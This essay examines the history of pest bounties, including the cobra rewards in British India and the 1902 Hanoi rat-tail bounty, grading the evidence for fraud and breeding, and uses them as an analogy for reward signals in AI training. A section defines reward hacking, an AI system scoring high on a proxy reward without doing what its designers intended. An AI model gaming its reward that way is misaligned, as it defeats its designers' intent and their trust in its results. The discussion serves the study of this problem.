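# What a century of pest bounty programmes shows about designing reward signals

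## How a pest bounty works and what it has in common with an AI reward

A pest bounty is a fixed public payment for each pest animal that a claimant says they have killed. The claimant usually hands in a body part, such as a tail, scalp or nose, as proof. Massachusetts and Virginia had bounty laws by the early 1630s, and American lawmakers had passed more than three hundred by 1896, according to T. S. Palmer's survey in the *Yearbook of the U. S. Department of Agriculture*. Hassall & Associates' *Economic Evaluation of the Role of Bounties in Vertebrate Pest Management* (1998), a consultants' study for the Australian government, dates Australia's first bounty to 1830. It paid two shillings for the tail of any unregistered dog loose in Sydney and three other towns.

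The sponsor of a pest bounty wants an endpoint, such as fewer pests, less crop damage or more surviving salmon. Endpoints are hard to pay for by the piece, so the sponsor pays for a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as an animal's tail. People who train AI systems are in a similar position. They cannot put their intentions directly into a training process, so they supply a reward signal, a number that training pushes the system to increase. In both cases, the payment or reward can go up while the endpoint stays the same or gets worse. Bounties have a much longer history than AI training, and clerks, courts and biologists have left records of it.

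### One claim, from kill to payment

The Australian state of Victoria runs a fox bounty that follows the usual sequence and pays A$14 a scalp. The 2026 season has closed. According to Agriculture Victoria's *Victorian Fox Bounty*, the bounty will return in March 2027 and is funded until the end of June 2027.

To claim the fox bounty in Victoria, a hunter hands in the fox's scalp. She cuts across the back of the skull behind the ears and pulls the skin forward to the tip of the nose, following the instructions in Agriculture Victoria's *Acceptable fox body parts*. The scalp must include both ears, the skin around both eyes and the nose, so that staff can confirm it came from a fox and from a single animal. She may dry or freeze it, but she cannot bring in a frozen block of scalps that staff can't separate and count. The department also chose the scalp to discourage hunters from stockpiling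 parts between seasons, according to the Warragul Drouin Gazette's *Fox bounty*.

Agriculture Victoria's *Bounty terms and conditions* describes the rest of the procedure. The hunter takes the scalp to a collection centre, which in most areas opens for two hours every four weeks during the season. She shows a Victorian driving licence or a land rates notice and signs a declaration that she meets the terms, which forbid buying, selling or trading scalps. Staff accept or reject each scalp, and their decision is final. The money reaches her bank account within 30 days.

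Verification means checking that a claim is true, before or after payment. In this scheme, some checks are stronger than others. The scalp is good evidence of the species and the number of animals, but it doesn't show where the fox died. For that, the state relies on the hunter's signature and its power to investigate.

Older schemes worked in the same way. *Bounties in Iowa* (1961) describes a 1799 law under which the claimant took a wolf's head to a justice of the peace, who removed the ears and made out a certificate. The claimant could use the resulting payment order to pay county taxes. Iowa's 1873 code, which Judge Granger quoted in *Bourrett v. Palo Alto County* (1898), required the receiving officer to deface or destroy each scalp so that nobody could claim on it again. In Minnesota, a town clerk certified the claim and the county auditor issued the warrant for payment, according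 to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Bounties and Rewards*. Some legislatures added a budget cap, a fixed limit on total payments after which the scheme stops paying.

None of these procedures includes checking on livestock such as lambs. Victoria accepts that it cannot eradicate foxes and aims to protect livestock and native wildlife, but it reports its results as counts of scalps. Dairy News Australia's *Fox scalps climb towards a million under bounty* gives a spokesperson's total of more than 985,000 since 2011. That total shows what the state bought, and it would rise if hunters worked harder or if foxes bred faster.

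People have interpreted such counts in opposite ways. PestSmart's *Fox Bounties*, an Australian factsheet, takes the rising number of scalps in Western Australia between 1928 and 1956 as a sign that the bounty failed. An official consulted by Hassall & Associates said the public in Queensland took a large yearly haul of dingo scalps as a sign of success. Neither interpretation is reliable without a separate count of the animals or a measure of the damage.

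The proof a bounty requires also affects how people kill pests. Hunters who need a body part will shoot or trap, because a poisoned animal may die where nobody finds it. Hassall & Associates object that this steers effort away from poisoning animals and destroying dens and burrows, methods that may work better.

### Gaming

Gaming means earning the reward in a way that does not serve the endpoint. Imagine a county that pays $2 for each ground squirrel tail. Claimants could game it in several ways:

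- Counterfeiting is making false proofs, or several proofs from one animal. A man cuts up a rabbit skin and sews the strips into six tails.
- Importing is claiming for animals killed outside the area that the scheme is meant to protect. A family drives in with a sack of tails from the next county, which pays nothing.
- Farming is breeding, rearing or sparing pests in order to claim for them. A trapper lets every pregnant female go.
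- Claiming twice needs only a careless clerk. A boy fishes Friday's tails out of the courthouse bin and brings them back on Monday.
- Handing in the wrong species can be fraud or an honest mistake. A hunter brings the tails of harmless tree squirrels, and the clerk cannot tell the difference.

This was already known in 1896, when Palmer wrote that no state had satisfactorily overcome the problem of imported, counterfeit and purpose-bred animals.

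Some people can profit from farming pests for the bounty, even though bounty collectors often suffer from the pests themselves. Hassall & Associates give an example. Suppose each pest does $14 of damage by society's estimate but only $10 by the landholder's. A $4 bounty makes up the difference, and the landholder has no reason to breed pests, because each one costs $10 and brings in $4. But a professional trapper with no crops loses nothing to the pests and can collect the same bounty, so the trapper is better off with more of them. The same is true of anyone who loses less than $4 per pest.

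The bounty rate matters too. Hassall & Associates report that when South Australia raised its dingo bounty from $2 to $6, the number of scalps handed in rose from 2,865 in 1969 to 19,382 in 1970. The state then cut the rate to $4 and received fewer than 2,000. They treat the episode as a warning that high rates attract fraud and farming. That may be right, but the totals alone can't show whether the increase came from fraud or harder hunting. Oddly, $4 brought in fewer scalps than $2 had two years earlier. Hunters may have thinned out the dingoes in 1970, or claimants may have used up a stockpile of scalps.

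### When every claim is true

A bounty can also fail without any cheating, mainly because the surviving pests keep breeding. Hunters would have to kill about 70% of feral pigs every year just to stop the population growing, according to studies collected by Hassall & Associates. But bounties typically reduce pest numbers by 2 to 10%, according to the Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group. Hunters also tend to take young and inexperienced animals, many of which would have died that year anyway. And a standard bounty pays for every kill, including those that farmers would have made without payment.

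Sometimes a bounty pays for kills in the wrong place. Wombats damage fences, so Victoria paid for dead wombats until 1966. The payment encouraged trapping in places with plenty of wombats but no fences.

Victoria's fox bounty of 2002–03 produced close to 200,000 dead foxes, but a review cited by the Invasive Species Council found that it had reduced fox abundance in less than 4% of the state. Phillip Island, off the Victorian coast, has a longer record and a clearer outcome to measure, because foxes there were killing little penguins. Kirkwood, Sutherland and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons from long-term predator control*, judged the island's bounty ineffective after 30 years. The coordinated programme that followed no longer paid for carcasses, but it still gave up poison baiting early on, partly because other methods produced carcasses, "a tangible result". Predation on penguins became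 negligible only after 2006, when a dedicated team baited the whole island regularly.

One exception is eastern England, where trappers eradicated the coypu, a large aquatic rodent. PestSmart credits bounty payments with keeping the trappers at work until they had caught the last difficult animals. The population was small and isolated, and the outcome that mattered was the number of animals left.

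### The reward signal in AI training

Reinforcement learning, the usual name for training on a reward signal, runs in a loop. The system produces an output, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and a scoring procedure assigns it a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The loop often repeats many thousands of times.

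*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes two common sources for an AI system's reward. Designers write a scoring rule by hand, or they infer one from human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent. In both cases the system learns from a proxy, because the true reward, which is what the designers care about, is not directly accessible. In the squirrel county, the true reward would be damage avoided, and the proxy is $2 a tail.

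Reward hacking is an AI system getting high reward without doing what its designers intended. Researchers have tried to make this exact, and their definitions do not all pick out the same cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* it is enough that in some situation some action earns far more proxy reward than true reward, so a single sewn tail would qualify. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), compare the system with a baseline. They write J(π, R) for the true reward that a policy π, meaning a way of behaving, can expect to collect. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if

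J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

that is, if it does worse on the true reward than the baseline policy did. In their traffic example the true reward is short total commuting time, and the baseline is typical human driving. For the county, the baseline would be whatever farmers did about squirrels before the bounty. Sewn tails that waste money and leave the damage unchanged would not count. Farming that left more squirrels in the fields than before would.

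An earlier paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), examines whether a proxy can be completely safe from this. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is extremely strict. Total reward is a weighted sum over how often the system takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward weight those actions differently enough to rank some behaviours differently, then among all possible behaviours, some change raises one sum and lowers the other. The only exception is when one of the two rewards is constant, which makes it useless for training. The result proves that a bad behaviour exists, but not that training will find it.

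The man sewing tails to collect a bounty knows what the county wants and ignores it. But an AI system can exploit its reward without knowing what its designers want, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

The best-known general statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks set targets for measures of the money supply, relying on statistical relationships that had held in the past. Those relationships broke down, and seemed to break down worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The economist Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as "a humorous, throwaway line", according to his own account, reproduced in the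 blog post *goodharts law* (2018).

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, from *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, trace it further back, to Keith Hoskin. They use "gaming" to mean bending rules but not outright fabrication, which is too narrow for bounties because it would exclude the sewn tails.

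Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Kerr complained that organisations regularly reward one behaviour while hoping for another, as when a university hopes for good teaching but promotes people for research. His remedy was to align the reward with the behaviour wanted. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that later writers came to assume that measuring and paying for a thing was enough to get it.

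*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argues that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a mismatched reward can be a sensible way to do it. This applies to some bounties. The reasons Hassall & Associates list for starting a bounty include extra income for farmers on poor land and a government's wish to be seen doing something. A scheme that pays for tails may serve both aims well without protecting crops.

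### Grading the evidence

Hood and Piotrowska illustrate gaming with what they call a "famous if perhaps apocryphal" cartoon from the Soviet magazine *Krokodil*, in which a nail factory meets a target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. The cartoon can explain the idea even if nothing like it ever happened, but it isn't evidence that targets set in tons work worse than other kinds. Many bounty stories have the same weakness, so it helps to grade each claim of gaming by the evidence for it.

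| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rumoured | No named witness or record |
| Alleged | A named official or a report of the time states it |
| Documented | Records, a confession, a prosecution or a physical examination |
| Measured | Somebody counted it by a stated method |

Each grade applies to a specific claim about a scheme, not to the whole scheme. For Victoria's 2002–03 bounty, the Invasive Species Council mentions "anecdotal evidence" that people brought in foxes from other states. That is a rumour because no witness is named, even if the count of scalps is reliable. The evidence about a Queensland pig bounty is slightly stronger. R. Benson, an official of the sugar industry's research bureau, told Hassall & Associates that more than half the pigs were believed to come from outside the bounty area, although each application for payment needed a signed letter from the landholder.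 That is an allegation, and it is useful because it gives a reason to doubt a particular check. Phillip Island's penguin deaths are measured, because Kirkwood and colleagues monitored the number that foxes killed.

The 1799 wolf law made claimants swear that they had not spared any breeding female in order to increase the supply of wolves. Legislators were evidently worried about people farming wolves for the bounty, but the oath doesn't prove that anyone was doing it.

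If nobody bred cobras for the reward in British India, designers can't learn from that bounty how to prevent farming. The same caution applies to reports of rat farming in Hanoi. A high evidence grade doesn't establish how common a fraud was, because one conviction proves only one case. A scheme with no recorded fraud may have had honest claimants or clerks who never checked.

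## The cobra bounty in British India: what the records show

The best-known story of a bounty going wrong takes place in Delhi under British rule. The government thought the city had too many cobras and offered money for dead ones. People began breeding cobras to collect the money. Officials found out and cancelled the bounty, so the breeders released their now-worthless snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before.

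The German economist Horst Siebert named the story in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, according to Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024). "Cobra effect" now means any solution that makes a problem worse. People who tell the story are often vague about who ran the scheme. For example, the finance professor Vikas Mehrotra credited it to "the British governor, or whoever" in a 2012 podcast that appears in The Dish's *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012). In The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), the economist Bibek Debroy found "little historical evidence" for any of it.

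The British paid for dead snakes in many parts of India for decades, and some officials suspected people of breeding snakes for the bounty. The fullest account is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake rescue and conservation group that wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect". The society quotes newspapers and government files of the time and concludes that the breeding almost certainly never happened, which is a stronger claim than some of the original documents support.

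### Madras and Bengal

According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a minister told the House of Commons in May 1873 that snakes had apparently killed 14,529 people in India in 1869. The questioner had asked whether the government would do more to destroy the snakes.

The Madras Presidency, a large province in the south, had begun a reward scheme the year before, paying two annas, or threepence, for each poisonous snake. People handed in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. Over the full year the government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. The Friends of Snakes Society takes these figures from the *Morning Advertiser* of September 1873. The annual payment and snake count are at least consistent with each other, since £15,728 at threepence each comes to 1,258,240 snakes.

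On 28 May 1873 the Madras government halved the reward to one anna and limited it to cobras. The newspaper's writer guessed that the government had "repented of its liberality". The society treats cost as clearly the reason, but does not quote any reason from the order itself. Given the size of the bill, cost probably was the reason. The government may also have limited the reward to cobras to stop paying for harmless snakes, a common problem elsewhere.

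The same article mentioned an allegation that some people "used to breed cobras on purpose to get the rewards". The writer named no source and doubted it, because Madras had so much uncultivated scrub that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited. Even if every snake handed in during March 1873 had been a newly hatched cobra, breeders would have needed more than 14,000 clutches, based on the 20 to 30 eggs per clutch that the surgeon Sir Joseph Fayrer gave in *On Serpent-Worship and on the Venomous Snakes of India* (1892). Some people could still have bred snakes on a small scale, but breeding can't explain the rise from 74 to 425,057.

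The Madras scheme dwindled over several years, whereas in the Delhi story the bounty is cancelled overnight. Fayrer's 1878 table of rewards still lists one anna per snake in Madras. In 1889 the province paid for only 340 snakes, and in 1890 it recorded none destroyed.

Reported deaths in Madras don't suggest that snakebite got worse as the payments shrank, or that released snakes overran the province, although figures for the years just after 1873 would be a better test. Madras reported 1,033 snakebite deaths in 1871–72 and 2,094 in 1872–73, the year of the great haul, according to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012). By Fayrer's figures, it reported 1,587 in 1889 and 1,424 in 1890. These counts are unreliable, however. The army surgeon Edward Nicholson, in *Indian Snakes* (1874), gave 2,192 deaths for 1869, before the scheme began, and warned that "snake-bite"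 covered many suspicious deaths in country districts. The apparent doubling during the bounty year may therefore be due more to record-keeping than to a change in the number of snakebites.

One trial in Bengal failed for lack of claimants. It began in November 1873 or 1874 and ran for six months, outside the snake season. Most divisions reported no cobras. The bounty of two annas was about a day's pay, but the work was dangerous and uncertain, and people in Howrah had to travel several hours to bring the cobras in alive. The *Friend of India and Statesman* called the trial an "almost complete failure" in December 1874.

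Two years later the *Driffield Times*, an English provincial paper, reported that 82,391 cobras had been killed in Bengal in 1875, and repeated an insinuation that claimants had reared nine-tenths of them in their back yards. The Friends of Snakes Society, which found both articles, calls this absurd, since it would mean more than 74,000 cobras reared at home. A scheme that ran through the rainy season would have collected far more snakes even without breeding. The size of the reward may also have increased the number, because Fayrer's 1878 table lists it as four annas in Bengal.

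### Nicholson's dilemma over price

Nicholson ran the best-recorded trial of the period. Bangalore had spent 550 rupees on snake rewards in 1870 and 500 in 1871. He found that only about 5% of the snakes the city paid for in 1871 were venomous. Office messengers with no training in telling one snake from another had decided which snakes qualified. In 1873 the government of Mysore, the state around Bangalore, handed the rewards over to him as an experiment.

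People probably brought in many of the harmless snakes by honest mistake. Nicholson wrote that every Indian he had met believed one small harmless species to be deadly. An Englishman reputed to be an authority on snakes once told him that a rat snake was a cobra and pointed out what he said were its poison fangs. The British Library quotes Nicholson's description of townsmen arriving with a harmless snake noosed to the end of a long stick, followed by a crowd admiring their courage.

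Nicholson's remedy was to check the snakes himself. He offered eight annas for each cobra, and people mostly brought them in alive for him to kill. Between May and September 1873, claimants brought in 1,400 venomous snakes, 1,225 of them to him personally. People in one group of villages took up snake hunting enthusiastically and sent in bags of up to 20 cobras. By August he was receiving 32 snakes a day. The cost became so great that he cut the reward to three annas. People kept bringing in snakes after that, but more slowly.

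In his report to the government, he predicted that a low price would bring in too few cobras to reduce the population noticeably, while a high price would lead people to look for cobras "in distant places" and keep them alive until they could sell them. The government would then face unlimited costs, and Bangalore would have nearly as many cobras as before.

The second half of the dilemma is a forecast. Nicholson did not report catching anyone importing cobras. He had good reason to expect it, though, because inspecting a live cobra confirms its species and says nothing about where it came from. He also knew that people could store live snakes. Two men who used to bring him cobras got drunk one Sunday while playing with the ones they were keeping for Monday, and both were bitten. (They recovered. Nicholson gave the worse-bitten man water coloured pink with dentifrice.)

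The first half rests on his estimate of how many cobras there were. He guessed from the numbers people caught on a small area that Bangalore had about 1,000 cobras per square mile, or 20,000 across the 20 square miles of the town and its surroundings. He thought the area could supply 2,000 a year for years to come, so even a successful bounty would remove only about a tenth of them annually, and the rest would go on breeding. The estimate is rough, and a much lower density would weaken his argument.

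A bounty covering all of India would leave nowhere nearby to import snakes from, but Nicholson thought the bill would be ridiculous. In the Bengal district of Bankura, people had claimed bounties on 44,450 supposedly venomous snakes between May and December 1869. He assumed that the snakes came from about 150 square miles around the district office and scaled up the cost to all of India, which gave a total of 170 million rupees a year.

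Nicholson thought such schemes wasted public money, and he complained in the same book that rewards for killing dogs were often a cover for embezzlement. He would therefore have had every reason to mention cobra breeding if he had come across it, but he accuses nobody of it in his chapter on extermination schemes. He recommended letting people choose whether to kill cobras, and the Chief Commissioner of Mysore agreed.

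### Bombay asks the naturalists

In the Bombay Presidency, the rumour affected policy. In April 1877 officials reviewed the previous year's returns, which included 140,828 snakes from the coastal district of Ratnagiri and 9,980 from Satara. They considered raising the reward but decided against it, because that would be "simply to put a premium on breeding them". The officials were predicting what people would do, and the Friends of Snakes Society points out that the officials' resolution cites no breeder, investigation or expert.

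Ten years later the Bombay government asked the Bombay Natural History Society about rumours that people in the two districts frequently bred snakes for the reward. The society's honorary secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied on 8 June 1887, and its journal printed an extract as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). He called breeding "highly improbable". As far as he knew, nobody had ever bred cobras in captivity. The two important vipers in those districts bear live young, and he doubted that anyone could breed them without a carefully built snake house.

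Phipson then explained where he thought the rumours came from. Forest people often picked up snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young turned out to be venomous. He thought the government should encourage this. He also thought it "quite possible" that people had occasionally held a pregnant saw-scaled viper for a short time and claimed for the young as soon as they were born, and he saw "little or no harm" in that.

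Both practices count as farming, but keeping the eggs probably served the government's purpose. Suppose a man finds 20 cobra eggs. If the government pays only for snakes, he earns nothing by smashing the eggs and may leave them where they are. If he keeps them until they hatch, the government pays for 20 dead snakes that might otherwise have grown up near a village. The main danger is that some escape.

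Holding a pregnant viper until she gives birth is harder to defend. Killing her at once would also destroy the young, for a single reward. A claimant who waits a few days collects a reward for her and another for each of the young, so the government pays more to remove the same number of snakes.

The Friends of Snakes Society reports both practices fairly but calls Phipson's reply unequivocal. The journal's editors were less sure. They added that district officers frequently referred to such rumours and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better", a remark the society leaves out. Phipson gave an expert opinion on what was biologically likely, and the note contains no record of anyone going to Ratnagiri to check.

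### Fayrer and the case against breeding

Fayrer, the India Office's senior medical adviser, wanted larger, better organised rewards. In a note of November 1891 he dismissed the breeding objection as "obviously a futile one", arguing that poisonous snakes take so long to grow that raising them would never pay. The government in Calcutta circulated his note to the provinces.

Fayrer repeated the argument at a meeting in London in March 1892, after reading a paper on Indian snakes. W. B. Beatson, a surgeon-general who had spent thirty years in India, told the meeting that rewards led people to keep snakes and breed them. "That would not pay," Fayrer replied. Beatson said he had heard of it being done. Fayrer still disagreed, but accepted that governments were wasting money on harmless snakes.

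Fayrer had a motive to dismiss the breeding rumour, because it was an objection to a policy he was promoting. The Friends of Snakes Society argues that his support for killing snakes makes his testimony more valuable, but if anything it makes his testimony less valuable.

His reasoning also assumes that breeders would have to raise snakes to full size, but Phipson's letter implies that people in Bombay could claim for hatchlings. In 1889 Bombay paid 7,848 rupees for 433,795 snakes, or about one rupee for every 55. At that rate, a clutch of 30 young cobras would have brought in roughly half a rupee, about four days' pay by the Bengal wages of 1874. That might have been worth the trouble for someone who had found the eggs in the forest. Keeping, feeding and mating adult cobras would have been much less profitable, even if anyone knew how.

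The claim reached Parliament in 1907. An MP named Rees asked John Morley, the Secretary of State for India, to consider ending the rewards, and stated as fact that they encouraged professional snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes. Morley neither confirmed nor denied this in his written answer (Hansard, 1907). He wrote that local governments could offer rewards as they saw fit, that the total for all of India usually came to no more than £200 a year, and that he saw no reason to interfere.

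The Friends of Snakes Society doesn't mention Beatson or Rees. It says it found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and Beatson's and Rees's statements don't provide one. It also argues that the rumour came from colonial prejudice, since nobody made similar claims about tigers or wolves in India. The *Driffield Times* article is plainly prejudiced, but prejudice can't be the whole explanation, because Americans suspected their own neighbours of rearing wolves and coyotes for bounties.

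### Grading the Delhi story

None of these newspapers, letters, speeches and official papers mentions a cobra bounty in the city of Delhi or describes a mass release of snakes anywhere. But Delhi belonged to the Punjab at the time, and the Punjab paid a reward for snakes, listed as two annas in Fayrer's 1878 table. People there destroyed 68,501 snakes in 1889. So a Delhi resident may well have been able to claim a reward, and a local file with more detail could still turn up.

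| Claim | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Governments in British India paid for dead snakes | Official returns of snakes and payments | Documented |
| Delhi had its own cobra bounty | Modern retellings only | Rumoured |
| Clerks paid for harmless snakes | Nicholson's 5% figure for Bangalore, given without a method; Fayrer's remarks | Alleged |
| People kept wild eggs until they hatched | Phipson's letter | Alleged |
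| People held pregnant vipers until they gave birth | Phipson thought it possible | Rumoured |
| People bred snakes for the reward | Beatson's hearsay in 1892; Rees's assertion in 1907 | Alleged |
| High rewards drew cobras from far away | Nicholson's forecast | No case reported |
| A government cancelled its bounty because of breeding | Modern retellings only | Rumoured |
| Breeders released their snakes | Modern retellings only | Rumoured |

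The newspaper stories of 1873 and 1876 don't raise the evidence grade for the claim that people bred snakes, because both repeated an accusation from unnamed people without endorsing it. The claim that breeders released their snakes is the most weakly supported part of the story, but without it the story is not an example of a solution making the problem worse. The remaining Indian evidence suggests at most that the government paid too much for snakes.

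### Mosquitoes in Mandaluyong

The fear that people would breed pests to collect a bounty came up again in February 2025, when a district in the Philippines began paying for mosquitoes. Addition Hills, in the Metro Manila city of Mandaluyong, has about 170,000 residents. It had 44 dengue patients, and children had died. Its elected head, Carlito Cernal, offered one peso, a little over one US cent, for every five mosquitoes or larvae, dead or alive.

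The Department of Health called the idea well-intentioned but thought there might be better ways to deal with dengue (Inquirer.net, *Mandaluyong drive vs dengue*, 2025). Other critics warned that poor residents might breed mosquitoes for the money. Cernal told the Associated Press this was unlikely because the village would end the campaign as soon as the rise in cases eased (Newsday, 2025). An official also said the campaign would stop if the money ran out.

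Breeding was easier here than in any of the Indian schemes because mosquitoes need only standing water, and 1,000 larvae would have earned 200 pesos. But the claims were small. On the first day, 22 people handed in 649 mosquitoes and larvae and received 130 pesos between them, according to the Manila Shimbun. One of them, Miguel Labag, earned nine pesos for 45 larvae he had collected from water standing in plants near his home.

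PhilSTAR L!fe's *PISO per mosquito* (2025) reports that several days later a village official gave a running total of 525 larvae and 144 mosquitoes. That is only 20 more than the first day's count, so either people had almost stopped claiming or one of the counts was wrong. Most of the people bringing in larvae were health-centre workers, who had put traps in people's houses for mosquitoes to lay eggs in and emptied them after seven days. Like Phipson's egg collectors, they were letting pests develop before handing them in, and they also learned from the traps which areas had the most larvae.

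Nobody had reported anyone breeding mosquitoes by 25 February. At the advertised rate, the village had paid out only about 134 pesos, or roughly two US dollars, so a mosquito farm was unlikely. No later count seems to have been published.

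## The rat-tail bounty in Hanoi, 1902

In 1902 the French administration of Hanoi offered the public about one cent for every rat's tail. In response, people reportedly cut the tails off live rats, brought in rats from the countryside and bred them just outside the city. This story has more evidence behind it than the one about Delhi's cobras, which writers often tell alongside it. The historian Michael Vann found the administration's daily counts of dead rats and spent years looking for documents to explain them.

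Vann found the counts in 1995, in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. He was researching a dissertation on Hanoi and sometimes ordered files with odd titles as a break from tax and road-building records. One of them, "Destruction of Animals in the City", held about a hundred identical forms giving the number of rats killed each day in the city's first and second districts. Almost nothing in the file explained the numbers, so Vann pieced together the rest from other archives, memoirs and medical records. He published it in 2003 as a short article, "Of Rats, Rice, and Race". *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2018), by Vann and Clarke, retells the story as a comic strip, followed by essays and original documents.

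Popular versions of the story draw on Vann's work, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. Vann has also described the events in several interviews, and some details differ between them.

### Sewers and plague

France took Hanoi in the 1880s and rebuilt much of it. Vann described the result in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a 2020 interview with Franceschini. Villas in the new French Quarter had running water, flush toilets and, from the 1890s, modern sewers. Most people in the crowded Old Quarter fetched water from public fountains and had only gutter drains. The sewers helped against cholera, but they also suited brown rats, which had arrived from China on ships and trains. Residents reported rats climbing the outflow pipes and coming out of the toilets.

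Hanoi's rats were dangerous because they could spread bubonic plague. An epidemic had spread from Yunnan, in southern China, to Hong Kong, India and beyond. Alexandre Yersin had identified the plague bacillus in Hong Kong, and in 1898 Paul-Louis Simond had identified the role of rats and their fleas in spreading it. Yersin came to Hanoi in 1902 to found a medical school, and he and other doctors there worried that plague would reach the city from China.

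The goal was to keep people from catching plague. The number of dead rats was a reasonable proxy for success if the killing left fewer live rats near people's homes.

The city sent Vietnamese rat-catchers into the sewers and paid them for each rat, according to the blog Murder Is Everywhere (2017). They had to wade through human waste to catch animals that might carry plague. On 9 June the Resident-Superior of Tonkin, the senior French official in northern Vietnam, passed on complaints from French residents that they kept meeting rat-catchers covered in filth who had climbed out of manholes with hundreds of bloody dead rats. In July a Dr Serez reported that the workers were striking for higher pay.

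At some point the city extended the offer to anyone who brought in a tail. Accounts usually put the payment at one cent, a hundredth of an Indochinese piastre, though Vann told Franceschini it was "a few cents".

### Who killed the 20,112 rats?

The daily counts rose quickly for two months and then fell to nothing.

| Date in 1902 | Rats reported killed |
|---|---|
| First three days | About 500, 700 and 1,000 |
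| Last week of April | 7,985 over the week |
| 19 May | 7,442 |
| 30 May | 15,041 |
| 21 June | 20,112 |
| Last form, in July | 0 |

Vann said on the Freakonomics podcast in 2012 that the peak was 20,114 rats, on 12 June. This is presumably the count for 21 June, with the digits of the date swapped.

Who killed these rats is harder to establish. On Freakonomics, Vann attributed the counts to hired exterminators and said the city turned to the public only afterwards, because the teams were "not making a dent". Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, based on an interview with Vann, gives the same order of events and credits the peak to the hired squads. If this is right, the table's figures up to 21 June all come from the hired teams and none from the public bounty.

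Vann's interview with Franceschini contains a different account. Franceschini dated the bounty to April, and Vann did not correct him. Vann said that the sewer workers had refused to hunt rats and gone on strike, and that "hundreds of thousands of rats seemed to be killed" once the city offered money for tails. If this account is right, many of the rats in the table may have been counted from tails handed in by the public, and some of those rats may still have been alive.

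The complaints of 9 June support the earlier version for at least part of the period, because they show that teams were still bringing whole rats out of the sewers less than two weeks before the peak. But the timing of the last forms fits the later version better. Vann has said that officials discovered the gaming about three months into the bounty. If the bounty began in April, they discovered it in July, when the counts reach zero. If the bounty began after the June peak, it ran into the autumn, which the forms do not cover.

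The file's origin is another reason for doubt. Vann and Clarke list its author as the *commissaire central*, the head of the city's police, and Vann told Franceschini that people delivered their tails to the police station, though in other interviews he says city hall. If the same office paid for tails and filled in the forms, it could have included the tails in the teams' rat counts. The paid teams probably account for most of the peak, but the two schemes may have overlapped.

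### Tailless rats, smuggled rats and rat farms

In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann says that after about three months, French health authorities noticed live rats without tails just outside Hanoi. Claimants had apparently cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could breed. The administration had therefore paid for rats that were still alive and carrying fleas. Vann doesn't name the officials or the document in which they reported this, so the claim is unconfirmed. It is more credible than a rumour because he is a historian describing colonial records, but a few tailless rats could also have lost their tails escaping from traps.

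Hanoi's rat catchers may have released rats simply because killing them was extra trouble. The usual explanation, that they wanted the rats to breed, is a little doubtful because a catcher who released a rat into a public sewer profited only if he caught its young himself, and another catcher might get to them first.

Vann also told both Gilbert and Franceschini that the French discovered a trade in rats from all over Tonkin. He told Franceschini that the smugglers brought in other rodents too, which suggests that clerks could not always tell which animal a tail came from. Killing a rat far out in the countryside did nothing to protect Hanoi, and a live one brought into the city could have carried infected fleas. The smuggling is also only alleged, and the evidence for it is thinner than for the tailless rats. Vann mentions no arrests or quantities, and he left the trade out of his account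 on Freakonomics. An earlier Saigoneer article, *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, says only that "reports also suggest" smuggling.

The evidence for rat farming is a little more specific. On Freakonomics, Vann described a health official visiting a village just outside the city limits, in an area known for smuggling and brothels. The official found people raising rats, cutting off their tails and taking the tails to city hall for the bounty. Vann told Gilbert about farms in several suburban villages, but he doesn't name the official or say how many rats there were.

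Rat farming is therefore also only alleged. A written report by the official would make it documented, and one may well exist. The documents that Vann and Clarke reprint include Dr Le Roy des Barres's report on deaths in Hanoi in 1903, two medical works on plague in Indochina and a French doctor's memoir. In his interviews, Vann does not say which of his sources describes the farms.

French officials had little reason to invent a story that made their own scheme look foolish, but they may have found it easier to blame Vietnamese trickery than to admit that the bounty had failed for other reasons. Vietnamese accounts that could settle the matter are scarce. Vann relies mainly on French records, and he likes the episode as a case of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful".

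### Why the city asked for tails

Officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, Vann told Gilbert, so they asked for only the tails. This was sensible in one respect, because fleas leave a rat's body as it cools, and people carrying fresh carcasses through central Hanoi could have spread the disease the city was trying to keep out. Tails were also easy to carry and count, and the city did not have to dispose of the bodies.

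A rat can survive without its tail, so Hanoi's clerks could count tails accurately and still not know how many rats had died. Victoria's fox bounty avoids this problem by requiring a scalp, which can only come from a dead fox. The clerks also could not tell where the rats had come from, but whole carcasses would not have shown that either.

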